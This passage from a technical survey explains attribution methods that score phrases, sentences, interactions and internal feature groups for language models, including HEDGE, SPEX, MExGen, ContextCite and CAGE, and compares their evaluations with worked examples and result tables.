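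One example compares BERT with an LSTM on a positive review containing "not a bad". HEDGE showed that BERT used the whole phrase and classified the review correctly. The LSTM did not capture the interaction between "not" and "bad", and the negative effect of "bad" caused it to misclassify the review.

HEDGE can still separate a negation from the word it negates, because it cuts where the interaction score is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive even though it contains "not good". If "good" alone raises the output by 0.6, "not" alone has no effect, and together they lower it by 0.4, their interaction is −1. Two unrelated words have an interaction of 0, so HEDGE would cut between "not" and "good" first. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that HEDGE's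 formula ignores interactions in which words reduce each other's effect.

### Phrases with gaps

Ju and colleagues merge upward but allow any two groups to join, even distant ones. They argue that transformers relate all words in parallel, so there is no reason to require neighbouring words. Some tasks also depend on distant words. In one of their examples, BERT predicts whether one sentence implies another, and the prediction depends on "available" in one and "has a" in the other.

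At each step, the method merges the two groups that most affect each other's scores:

$$\phi(c_i, c_j) = \bigl|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\bigr|$$

Here $A(c_i)$ is the score of group $c_i$, and $A^{-c_j}(c_i)$ is its score after $c_j$ is removed. (The printed formula repeats $c_i$ in the second half, apparently by mistake.) The simplest choice for $A$ is leave-one-out, which measures how much the output falls when a group is removed. In "never fails", removing "never" lowers the output by 0.9 if "fails" is present, but raises it by 0.3 if "fails" is absent. The score of "never" therefore changes by 1.2, and the score of "fails" changes by the same amount, from 0.7 to −0.5, so $\phi$ is 2.4, twice the interaction score.

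The method takes about $3n^2$ model calls for $n$ words, or half that if it stores earlier outputs. A text of 20 words needs about 1,200 calls and a text of 300 words about 270,000. Using LIME for $A$ takes many more calls, because each interaction score then requires its own set of altered copies.

Groups with gaps can be hard to read. In one review, the method first joined "intense" with "certainly", which Ju and colleagues interpret as emphasis. Merging also allows two groups to overlap only if one contains the other. For the earlier function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, a hierarchy that first joins features 1 and 2 cannot show features 2 and 3 as a separate pair.

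### Hierarchies compared with a flat list

Ju and colleagues compared their method with five others on BERT, using SST-2 (the two-class version of SST) and MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one above. They took the 10% or 20% of words with the highest scores and either deleted them or replaced them with padding. The table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, over the eight combinations of dataset, share of words removed and type of removal.

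| Method | Type of explanation | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | hierarchy, gaps allowed | 62.8 |
| LIME | single words | 56.2 |
| HEDGE | hierarchy of unbroken spans | 54.7 |
| L-Shapley | single words | 53.5 |
| Leave-one-out | single words | 52.5 |
| ACD | hierarchy of unbroken spans | 47.9 |

Both hierarchies of unbroken spans did worse than LIME's flat list of words. The method that allows gaps had the highest average and led on seven of the eight measures. LIME was slightly ahead on the eighth, which deletes 20% of the words on MNLI (75.3 to 74.8).

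However, the methods also score words differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. ACD may be at a particular disadvantage because Singh and colleagues developed its rules for LSTMs and convolutional networks, not for BERT's attention layers. Ju and colleagues built one version of their method with LIME and another with leave-one-out, and it isn't clear from the table which version was used. They write that the LIME version performed best, so 62.8 is probably its score, and the fairest comparison is then with LIME's 56.2.

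In another experiment, Ju and colleagues isolated the effect of allowing gaps by changing their method so that only neighbouring groups could merge. They measured how quickly BERT's accuracy fell as they replaced the top-ranked words with padding. This version clearly beat the corresponding flat list on both datasets, so a hierarchy limited to unbroken spans is no worse than single words. Allowing gaps improved the result further, whatever share of words they removed. Merging groups at random gave a small benefit on SST-2 for some shares and none on MNLI.

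LIME's position in the table is also uncertain. In an earlier, similar test on BERT and SST, Chen, Zheng and Ji deleted 20% of the words and found a fall of 13.4 points for LIME and 47.9 for HEDGE. Ju and colleagues found 49.7 for LIME and 44.1 for HEDGE. The two papers' results for leave-one-out and L-Shapley differed by less than 5 points, so the gap for LIME probably reflects different settings rather than a general difference between the tests. A likely cause is the number of altered copies, which strongly affected LIME's scores on images.

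These tests also provide little evidence about the phrases themselves, because a method can do well by identifying important words even if it combines them badly. Chen, Zheng and Ji took HEDGE's words from the bottom of the hierarchy, where every word stands alone. Ju and colleagues divided each group's score equally among its words before removing words.

To test the phrases more directly, Chen, Zheng and Ji took the highest-scoring phrase from each text and moved its words to random positions in the text. For the LSTM on SST, this lowered the predicted class's probability by 2.0 points with HEDGE's phrases and 1.5 with ACD's. For BERT, the drop was 12.4 points with HEDGE's phrases. Without a comparison with random phrases of the same length, it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from choosing the right phrase and how much from disturbing the word order.

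They also showed nine people the top-ranked words or phrases from 100 reviews, limited to five words, and asked them to guess the LSTM's predictions. The guesses were correct 89% of the time with HEDGE's phrases, 85% with LIME's single words and 68% with ACD.

### A faster hierarchy

Qian Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, build hierarchies with gaps without the search through interactions that Ju and colleagues use. Their method, Poincaré Explanation, maps BERT's word embeddings into a hyperbolic space, a curved space that is well suited to representing trees because the available room grows quickly with distance from the centre.

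The method learns one mapping that places words near the class they suggest, and another that reproduces their positions in a grammatical parse. It combines distances in these spaces with how much the model's output falls when words are removed. It then joins words in an order similar to that of a minimum spanning tree, which connects points with the smallest total length. On three text classification datasets, it was about six times as fast as the LIME version of Ju and colleagues' method and twice as fast as Jin and colleagues' method.

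It also did better than the leave-one-out version on the removal test. Deleting 20% of the words lowered the predicted class's probability by 23.5 points more on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and 6.7 points more on Yelp reviews. But this test again used scores for single words. In an ablation, the effect of removing words mattered more than either mapping did.

To gain this speed, Chen, Li and colleagues replace Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, arguing that a trained language model can fill in missing words from context. But these scores can add up to more than the words' joint effect. For "never fails", they are 0.9 and 0.7, a total of 1.6, although the two words together raise the output by only 0.4. The groups also depend on the grammatical parse as well as the model's behaviour. The experiments used BERT on texts averaging up to 256 tokens, so they don't show how well the method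 works on models that generate text.

### Searching for a few large interactions

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, looks for interactions directly and doesn't need a hierarchy. It treats each word as a switch that is either on or off. Any function of $n$ switches is a sum with one term for every possible set of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where $S$ is the set of visible words. The term for $T$ is positive if an even number of its words are visible and negative if the number is odd. The weight $F(T)$ measures how much that set matters. For "never fails", the weights are −0.1 for the empty set, −0.15 for "never", −0.05 for "fails" and 0.3 for the pair. The pair has the largest weight, exactly a quarter of its interaction score. Sets can overlap, so the result can include both "features 1 and 2" and "features 2 and 3".

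A text of 300 words has $2^{300}$ such sets, but SPEX assumes that only a few have large weights and that these contain few words. It chooses masks that sort the weights into 256 bins, in three different ways, so that a large weight is likely to have a bin to itself. It then repeats the measurements with shifted masks, which flip each weight's sign in a pattern that depends on the words in its set. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to identify the words from this pattern despite noise.

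With the paper's settings, SPEX needs roughly $3{,}840 \log_2 n$ model calls for $n$ words, or about 25,000 for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets with the small model Llama-3.2-3B. They measured accuracy by how well the explanation fitted the model's outputs on randomly masked texts ($R^2$). On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-word methods by up to 20%. For one question with a context of 128 sentences, the most important three-sentence interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

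In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold. They observed that when a large set of words has a high weight, its smaller subsets usually do too. In 20 examples each from sentiment analysis and image captioning, they took the most important interactions and removed one word or image patch from each. More than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the most important.

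ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs on random masks. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the weights from the trees without further calls to the language model. About 200 weights matched the accuracy of the full set.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on inputs of 256 to 512 words, and 64 to 128 sentences for one question-answering dataset, using DistilBERT and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, a linear model that gives each word or sentence its own score and sets many scores to zero. LASSO stopped improving as they added more masks, while ProxySPEX kept improving.

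The next table gives estimates of the number of model calls, based on the papers' formulas. The ProxySPEX estimate assumes $8n\log_2 n$ masks, the largest number used in the experiments.

| Method | 20 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| ACD, at most | 210 | 45,000 |
| HEDGE, at most | 3,000 | 718,000 |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | 1,200 | 270,000 |
| SPEX | 16,600 | 31,600 |
| ProxySPEX | 700 | 19,700 |

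Sparse search therefore has the greatest advantage on long inputs, but making almost 20,000 calls to a large model for one explanation still takes a lot of compute. Using sentences instead of words reduces the number of calls considerably, to about 3,100 for 64 sentences by the same formula.

The accuracy results come from random masks that hide about half the words, so a high $R^2$ means an explanation predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. It doesn't guarantee a correct prediction when someone removes a single phrase from the original. SPEX also replaces hidden words with the token for unknown words, which raises the same baseline problem for decoder-only models as padding and zeros do.

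A removal test that starts from the full text partly addresses the first concern. Butler and colleagues found that removing the inputs chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output significantly more than removing those chosen by LASSO. With the same number of calls, SPEX outperformed LASSO only on film reviews, because it had too few masks on the other datasets.

Even an accurate list of interactions can be hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction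 shows only which words jointly affected the answer. Testing the explanation would require rewriting the puzzle without its familiar wording.

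## Sentences and passages as units for large language models

ProxySPEX makes almost 20,000 model calls to find the interactions among 300 words, and people often give large language models much longer texts. Someone might ask for a summary of a 3,000-word report. If the summary has 200 tokens, scoring every word in the report for every token in the summary produces 600,000 scores. If the report has 150 sentences and the summary has 8, scoring sentences instead produces only 1,200.

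Researchers who explain large language models usually split the text into sentences or passages before scoring it. This keeps the number of model calls predictable, and removing a whole sentence is less likely to make the text read unnaturally than removing a single word. The drawback is that the boundaries come from punctuation and layout rather than from the model. If two sentences affect the output only in combination, their separate scores can't show it.

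### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, fixes the possible groups in advance but decides during the calculation how finely to divide them. It arranges the tokens in a binary tree, where each cluster splits in two until only single tokens remain. Starting at the top, it divides each cluster's credit between its two halves, much as Owen values do.

Suppose the output is 0 with the whole text hidden, 0.2 with only the left half visible, 0.5 with only the right half visible, and 1 with both. The left half adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.35. The right half adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is 0.65.

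The user sets a limit on the number of model calls. When the calls run out, all the tokens in an undivided cluster get the same score. If each half has 50 tokens and the method stops after the first split, every token on the left scores 0.007 and every token on the right 0.013. Although each token has a score, the scores show only that the right half matters more than the left.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no paper that describes PartitionSHAP. They also object that it explains one output token at a time, so each part of the input gets 200 scores for a 200-token summary. To compare it with their own method, they added up each part's scores. Because Shapley values are linear, the totals explain the sum of the output tokens' log probabilities.

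### How MExGen scores a long text

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, divides the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It finds phrases with a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Starting from the main word of the sentence, it turns every branch of up to ten words into a phrase and splits longer branches. It then merges some fragments, for example by joining "to" with "the store". Users can exclude parts of the input, such as the question or the fixed wording of a prompt template.

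MExGen also has to turn the output text into a number. If the model provides probabilities, MExGen measures how likely the original output $y^o$ remains when the input changes to $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of output tokens. This calculation may need probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary, because removing a key sentence can make the original words very unlikely. In that case, a service that reports only the few most likely tokens is not enough.

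If the model returns only text, without log probabilities, MExGen has it generate a new output and measures how similar that output is to the original. One measure, BERTScore, matches the words of the two texts by their embeddings. Another uses a separate model to estimate whether one text implies the other. The choice of measure affects which units rank highest. Log probabilities gave the most consistent results across the team's tests, so the team recommends using them where available. For news summaries, BERTScore gave the ranking closest to the one from log probabilities.

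To score the units, MExGen can use any of three methods whose number of calls grows in proportion to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out, described earlier, needs one call per unit.
- L-SHAP removes each unit together with up to two of its four nearest neighbours and averages the effects. There are 11 such sets of neighbours, so it needs at most 22 calls per unit.
- C-LIME fits a linear model, as LIME does, but uses only ten altered copies per unit and removes at most three units from each copy.

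Leave-one-out, L-SHAP and C-LIME can all miss a fact that appears twice. If an article gives a date in its first sentence and again in its last, removing either sentence leaves the date available for the summary, so leave-one-out gives both sentences a score near zero for the date. L-SHAP does the same because it never removes two sentences so far apart together. C-LIME sometimes removes both, but in fewer than 1% of copies for a text of 30 sentences.

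MExGen saves most of its calls by refining only the top units. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scaled the sentence scores to between −1 and 1, then divided at most three sentences into phrases if their absolute scores exceeded a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. For question answering, they divided only the top sentence, into words.

For a text of 30 sentences with 20 words each, C-LIME makes 300 calls to score the sentences. If it then divides three of them into six phrases each, scoring the resulting 45 units (27 sentences and 18 phrases) takes another 450 calls. The total is 750, compared with 6,000 for scoring every word.

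But this rule misses any decisive word in a low-ranked sentence. A sentence with a decisive word usually ranks high, because removing the sentence also removes the word, but it can rank low when effects within the sentence cancel. Suppose a summary calls a drug trial a success, and the article contains the sentence "The drug worked, but two patients died". If the first half raises the summary's score by 0.50 and the second lowers it by 0.45, the whole sentence scores 0.05. If the top sentence scores 0.40, the scaled score is about 0.13, below every threshold. MExGen reports the sentence as nearly irrelevant, although its two halves are among the strongest influences on the summary.

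### MExGen compared with PartitionSHAP

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods with perturbation curves on 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions about short passages from SQuAD. They removed units in order of score per token, which is XRAI's density rule applied to text. The table gives the area under the curve for the first 20% of tokens, and a higher area is better. PartitionSHAP used about as many model calls as whichever of C-LIME and L-SHAP used more.

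| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a wide margin only with DistilBart, a small summarisation model. Leave-one-out, the simplest way to score the units, also did much better than PartitionSHAP with DistilBart, so C-LIME's lead there probably comes more from the units than from how it scores them. With Flan-UL2, a larger model, leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP, so using sentences and phrases as units isn't enough to guarantee a better explanation.

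Comparing C-LIME with ordinary LIME on the same units isolates the effect of the scoring method. On XSUM with DistilBart, C-LIME did better than LIME as implemented in the Captum software library. C-LIME also did better than PartitionSHAP for at least the top 10% of tokens, but their curves sometimes crossed after that. This result supports MExGen mainly for short explanations.

### Passages in the context

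Many systems supply a language model with documents and ask it to answer from them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem of finding which parts of those documents led to the answer "context attribution". For a context $C$, a query $Q$ and a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the quantity of interest is the probability of the whole response:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\,(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

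Like LIME, *ContextCite* fits a simpler surrogate model, which predicts how the probability of the language model's response changes when parts of the context are missing. It can also explain a single statement in the response.

The product of the token probabilities is very sensitive to the length of the response. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. If removing a passage lowers each probability to 0.8, the product becomes about 130,000 times smaller. MExGen uses the average log probability per token, which with these probabilities falls only from −0.11 to −0.22, regardless of the response's length.

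A passage's score can differ from its value as a citation. A passage may state that Paris is the capital of France, but a model that learned this in training will give the same answer without it, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false claim because of it, the passage scores high without supporting the claim.

### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

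Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through those steps. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has three boxes of four pens and then gives away two pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The second step takes the 12 from the first, so a method that measures only the prompt's direct influence on the answer may miss the sentence about the boxes.

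*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) follows the influence through the intermediate steps. Its method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence was influenced by every sentence before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.

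For the pens, the influences might look like this:

| Generated sentence | Boxes | Giving away | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If only direct influence counts, the sentence about giving pens away is three times as important as the one about the boxes. CAGE also divides the intermediate step's 0.6 between the two sentences, in proportion to their influence on that step. The sentence about the boxes then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the one about giving pens away gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, which reverses their order.

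If $A$ is the table of influences for a longer text, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. Across three datasets and five underlying attribution methods, CAGE did better than direct influence alone in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% for information retrieval and multi-step questions, and 16% for maths problems.

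The choice of underlying method still mattered. On multi-step questions with the larger Llama model, CAGE lowered the area under the deletion curve for IG from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). Scoring sentences by removing them whole gave 0.341 even without CAGE, but that method had an advantage because it uses the same replacement as the test.

CAGE's other test, on the maths problems, is much weaker evidence. Walker and Ewetz inserted copies of "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences and measured how many real ones received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit, defined as 1 divided by the number of real sentences. CAGE raised this coverage by 40% on average. But if real and unrelated sentences alternate, as in their illustration, an explanation that scores every sentence equally gets perfect coverage. With four real sentences and three unrelated ones,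 each sentence would get a share of 0.143, which is within the accepted range of 0.125 to 0.375. CAGE could therefore improve its coverage just by spreading credit more evenly.

Setting negative scores to zero also discards evidence against the output. Walker and Ewetz do this because negative values can flip signs and cancel as they pass through the graph. When they allowed negative values and stopped normalising, the deletion result for removing whole sentences worsened from 0.186 to 0.214 on one model, but was still better than the 0.246 for direct influence alone.

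*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the answer by resampling that sentence. The model restarts just before the sentence, writes a different one and continues to an answer. If 80 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer with the original sentence, but only 50 of 100 do with a different one, the original sentence raises the chance of that answer by 30 percentage points.

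Resampling avoids leaving a gap in the text, since the model generates every replacement itself. But a replacement may express the same step in other words, and the comparison has to exclude such cases. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. For a chain of 100 sentences, 100 continuations per sentence would mean generating 10,000 continuations, many of them long.

### Summing or averaging token scores

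Methods that remove whole sentences score sentences directly, but IG and attention score tokens. Walker and Ewetz average the token scores over each pair of sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead sum the token scores in each prompt sentence for the gradient and attention methods they compare in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*.

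The two rules can produce very different rankings. Suppose a prompt contains these three sentences:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with evidence | 3 tokens at 0.20, 37 at 0 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Long, without evidence | 50 tokens at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Short, with evidence | 1 token at 0.20, 4 at 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

If the scores of 0.01 are only noise, summing the scores puts 50 tokens of noise above the short sentence with real evidence. Averaging puts the short sentence first, although the long sentence with real evidence contains three times as much evidence.

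Averages also depend on punctuation. If the writer splits the first sentence into a 10-token sentence with all the evidence and a 30-token sentence with none, the average for the sentence containing the evidence rises from 0.015 to 0.060. That moves it from second place to first, even if the model treats both versions the same way. Its sum stays at 0.60. Summing also preserves completeness, unlike averaging.

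For IG on text, where token scores are often noisy, neither summing nor averaging them is clearly better. Showing the sum alongside the sentence's length would at least let a reader see whether a high total comes from a few strong tokens or many weak ones. Scoring each sentence by removing it whole avoids this choice, but length matters again if the ranking uses score per token, as in MExGen's test.

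### Models available only through an interface

Companies often provide access to a language model only through an interface that returns text. MExGen can explain such a model, but it needs new calls to the model for every prompt. Rezaee and colleagues instead make most of their calls in advance and use the responses to train a surrogate, a smaller model that stands in for the original.

The surrogate is an energy-based model, which gives each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy. A low energy means the two fit together. The surrogate learns from real pairs and from false ones, such as a prompt paired with a response to a different prompt or with one written by a human or another model. It takes embeddings of whole sentences as input and does not use the original model's internal values.

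A separate network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen part of the response. If $x_S$ is the selected part of the prompt, $x_R$ the rest and $y_T$ the part of the response to explain, training minimises

$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_R, y_T) + \lambda\,|S|$$

where $E$ is the energy and $|S|$ stands for the amount of text selected. The selected sentences should fit the response well, and the rest should fit it badly. The last term keeps the selection short.

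Training the interpreter takes about 20,000 calls to the original model, after which it explains new prompts without calling that model again. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that this saves calls overall after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME makes 1,000 calls for a typical prompt of 15 sentences. C-LIME's rule of ten calls per unit would need only 150 calls for the same prompt, and at that rate the interpreter would save calls only after about 133 prompts.

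To test faithfulness, they asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then had the models write again from only the selected facts, measured how well the new text implied the original target sentence, and repeated this with the selected facts removed. The table gives the first result minus the second, so higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
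| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME with text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own choice of facts | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching similar words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The energy-based method was much better than a random choice and slightly worse than LIME. Rezaee and colleagues write that it did better than the models' own explanations, but in the table this is true only for Llama. For Gemma, asking the model which facts mattered gave the best result.

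These numbers also depend on how one measures whether the sentence survives. When the measure was the probability of the original words, simple word matching scored 0.725 for Llama and the energy-based method only 0.124. This task is unusually easy for word matching because a biography written from a list of facts repeats many of their words.

A more basic limitation is that the method explains the surrogate rather than the original model. The surrogate learns which prompts and responses tend to go together, and two sentences can fit together even if one did not cause the other. In the earlier example about Paris, the method would probably credit the passage about the French capital even if the original model had ignored it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. For an important decision, someone would still have to test the explanation by removing the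 selected sentences and querying the original model.

### Grouping features inside the model

All the units so far are parts of a text, but researchers also group parts of the model itself. They use small auxiliary networks to break a model's internal activity into internal features, patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as mentions of Texas. These features are sparse, which means that only a few are active at any time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how such features influence each other and the output. (The graphs of Walker and Ewetz have the same name but connect tokens or sentences.)

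Even after pruning, a graph can contain hundreds of internal features, many with nearly the same meaning. Researchers therefore group them by hand into supernodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one supernode might contain all the features for Texas, the intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), this grouping can take a researcher one to two hours per graph.

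Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. It writes a short description of each feature based on five texts that activate it and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, then merges or drops groups where necessary. It keeps features that represent a concept separate from features that make the model being explained say it. A graph with about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 costs 61 cents.

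They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped, all from the small model Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick either the one feature out of ten that belonged to it or the five texts out of ten that activated it.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
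| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups' lead in the first column is not a fair measure of quality, because GPT-5 mini formed those groups from written descriptions of the features and the test uses the same kind of descriptions. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph, which a description doesn't show. The test with texts is less circular, and the two kinds of grouping scored about the same on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the groups made by people scored slightly higher, at 72.0% to 70.9%.

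A test on 100 questions about capitals gives better evidence that the groups can reveal how the model works. The model had to identify a US state as an intermediate step in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The automatic method found a supernode for that step in 97 cases. In two of the remaining three, it missed features for the step that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

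Patel and colleagues then changed all the features in each supernode together, which tests their joint effect. Switching them off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it. But the instructions to GPT-5 mini mention neighbouring states and nearby countries, so they may suit this task better than others.

They also applied the method to 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, chose ten graphs to inspect closely with the help of another language model, and found two of them interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the prompt didn't mention water. The model later named the Fork of the Flathead River, so it may have been planning ahead.

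The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure found in earlier research. It ignores each feature's layer and text position, and how features influence each other. It can therefore put two features with similar descriptions in the same supernode even if only one affects the answer.

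## Comparing explanations that use different units

Suppose a review has 100 words in five sentences of equal length, and a sentiment model outputs 1 if the word "dreadful" is present and 0 otherwise. One explanation ranks "dreadful" first, another ranks the sentence containing it first, and both are correct. In a deletion test, the output falls to 0 after removing 1% of the words with the word-level ranking, but only after removing 20% with the sentence-level ranking. If the horizontal axis counts units instead of words, the two rankings tie because the output reaches 0 after one step with either.

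How researchers draw the curve also affects the result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines so they can average curves from texts of different lengths. They plot the change in output and measure the area over the first 20% of tokens. In the example, the largest possible area is 0.20. The word-level explanation gets 0.195. The sentence-level one gets 0.10 because the straight line adds area for a gradual change that nobody measured. If the curve stayed flat until the whole sentence was removed, the sentence-level explanation would get 0.

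However, an axis that counts words favours small units only if the method can score them accurately. Suppose the sentence contains three synonyms for "dreadful", and any one of them is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing a single word then doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out scores all 100 words at zero and their order is arbitrary. A random order removes the last of the three synonyms after about 76 words on average. Leave-one-out on whole sentences ranks the right sentence first, so it removes all three after only 20 words.

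### What each horizontal axis rewards

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that lets users draw their own groups of words and then scores them. To avoid favouring large groups, *CafGa* plots the share of words removed rather than the share of groups. This makes no difference when groups are equal in size, since removing one of five equal sentences removes 20% of the groups and 20% of the words. But if a user keeps one 20-word sentence whole and makes each of the other 80 words its own group, removing the sentence removes 1.2% of the groups and 20% of the words.

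Images have the same problem, and researchers have tried different axes for them.

| Horizontal axis | What it rewards | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Large units | How much of the input each step removes |
| Share of image area | A few influential pixels, even if scattered | That some pixels convey more than others |
| Compressed image size | Connected regions and plain surfaces | That speckle takes up space without showing much of the image |
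| Share of tokens or words | Short units with accurate scores | That "not" can matter more than "the" |

Compressed size, the axis of XRAI's Performance Information Curves, has no established counterpart for text. One option would be to weight each word by how hard it is for a language model to predict, so that a surname would count for more than "the". But this would penalise explanations that point to unusual names, which are the kind of shortcut an explanation should reveal.

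*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) shows how much it can matter whether explanations are compared by area or by number of units. On images of handwritten digits, its method scored 96.16% for faithfulness with the 200 top-ranked pixels. With patches of 7 by 7 pixels as units, it scored 92.67% with the top five patches (245 pixels) and 95.08% with the top ten (490 pixels). Single pixels are clearly better by area, because patches score lower even with more than twice as many pixels. But five patches score almost as high as 200 pixels, so patches do well when the comparison is by number of units.

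### Tokens and spans at equal length

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. They tried to remove the effect of unit size by giving every explanation the same number of tokens. If the top pair of spans contained nine different tokens, the other two explanations could also use nine. They formed the spans by using the Louvain algorithm to find clusters in a network of interactions between tokens.

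The models were BERT and BART, which is an encoder-decoder model. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking a claim against evidence. Two models, two tasks and three scoring techniques gave 12 comparisons.

When the test removed the chosen tokens and checked whether the prediction changed, single tokens were best in seven comparisons, pairs of tokens in the other five, and spans in none. When the test kept only the chosen tokens and checked whether the prediction stayed the same, spans were best in seven and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues explain that spans include context words that don't drive the prediction. Removing those words uses up part of the token limit, but keeping them leaves the model with more coherent text.

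Comparing explanations of equal length therefore doesn't show which unit is better. The second result is also less certain than the first, because explanations with spans did little or no better than a random choice of tokens on the fact-checking task.

### What people prefer

Perturbation tests don't measure whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Boyle and colleagues studied this in two stages. In the first, ten people used *CafGa* to explain a language model's answers in five types of task, including sentiment analysis, questions that require several facts, and finding errors in prompts. Six had worked with machine learning, and none had used attribution before. In the second, four experts saw ten sets of three explanations, one made by a participant, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. From each set, they chose the explanation that best informed them of the model's reasoning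 and whether it was correct.

| Task | Made by a person | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Errors in prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that need several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| **All** | **64%** | **28%** | **8%** |

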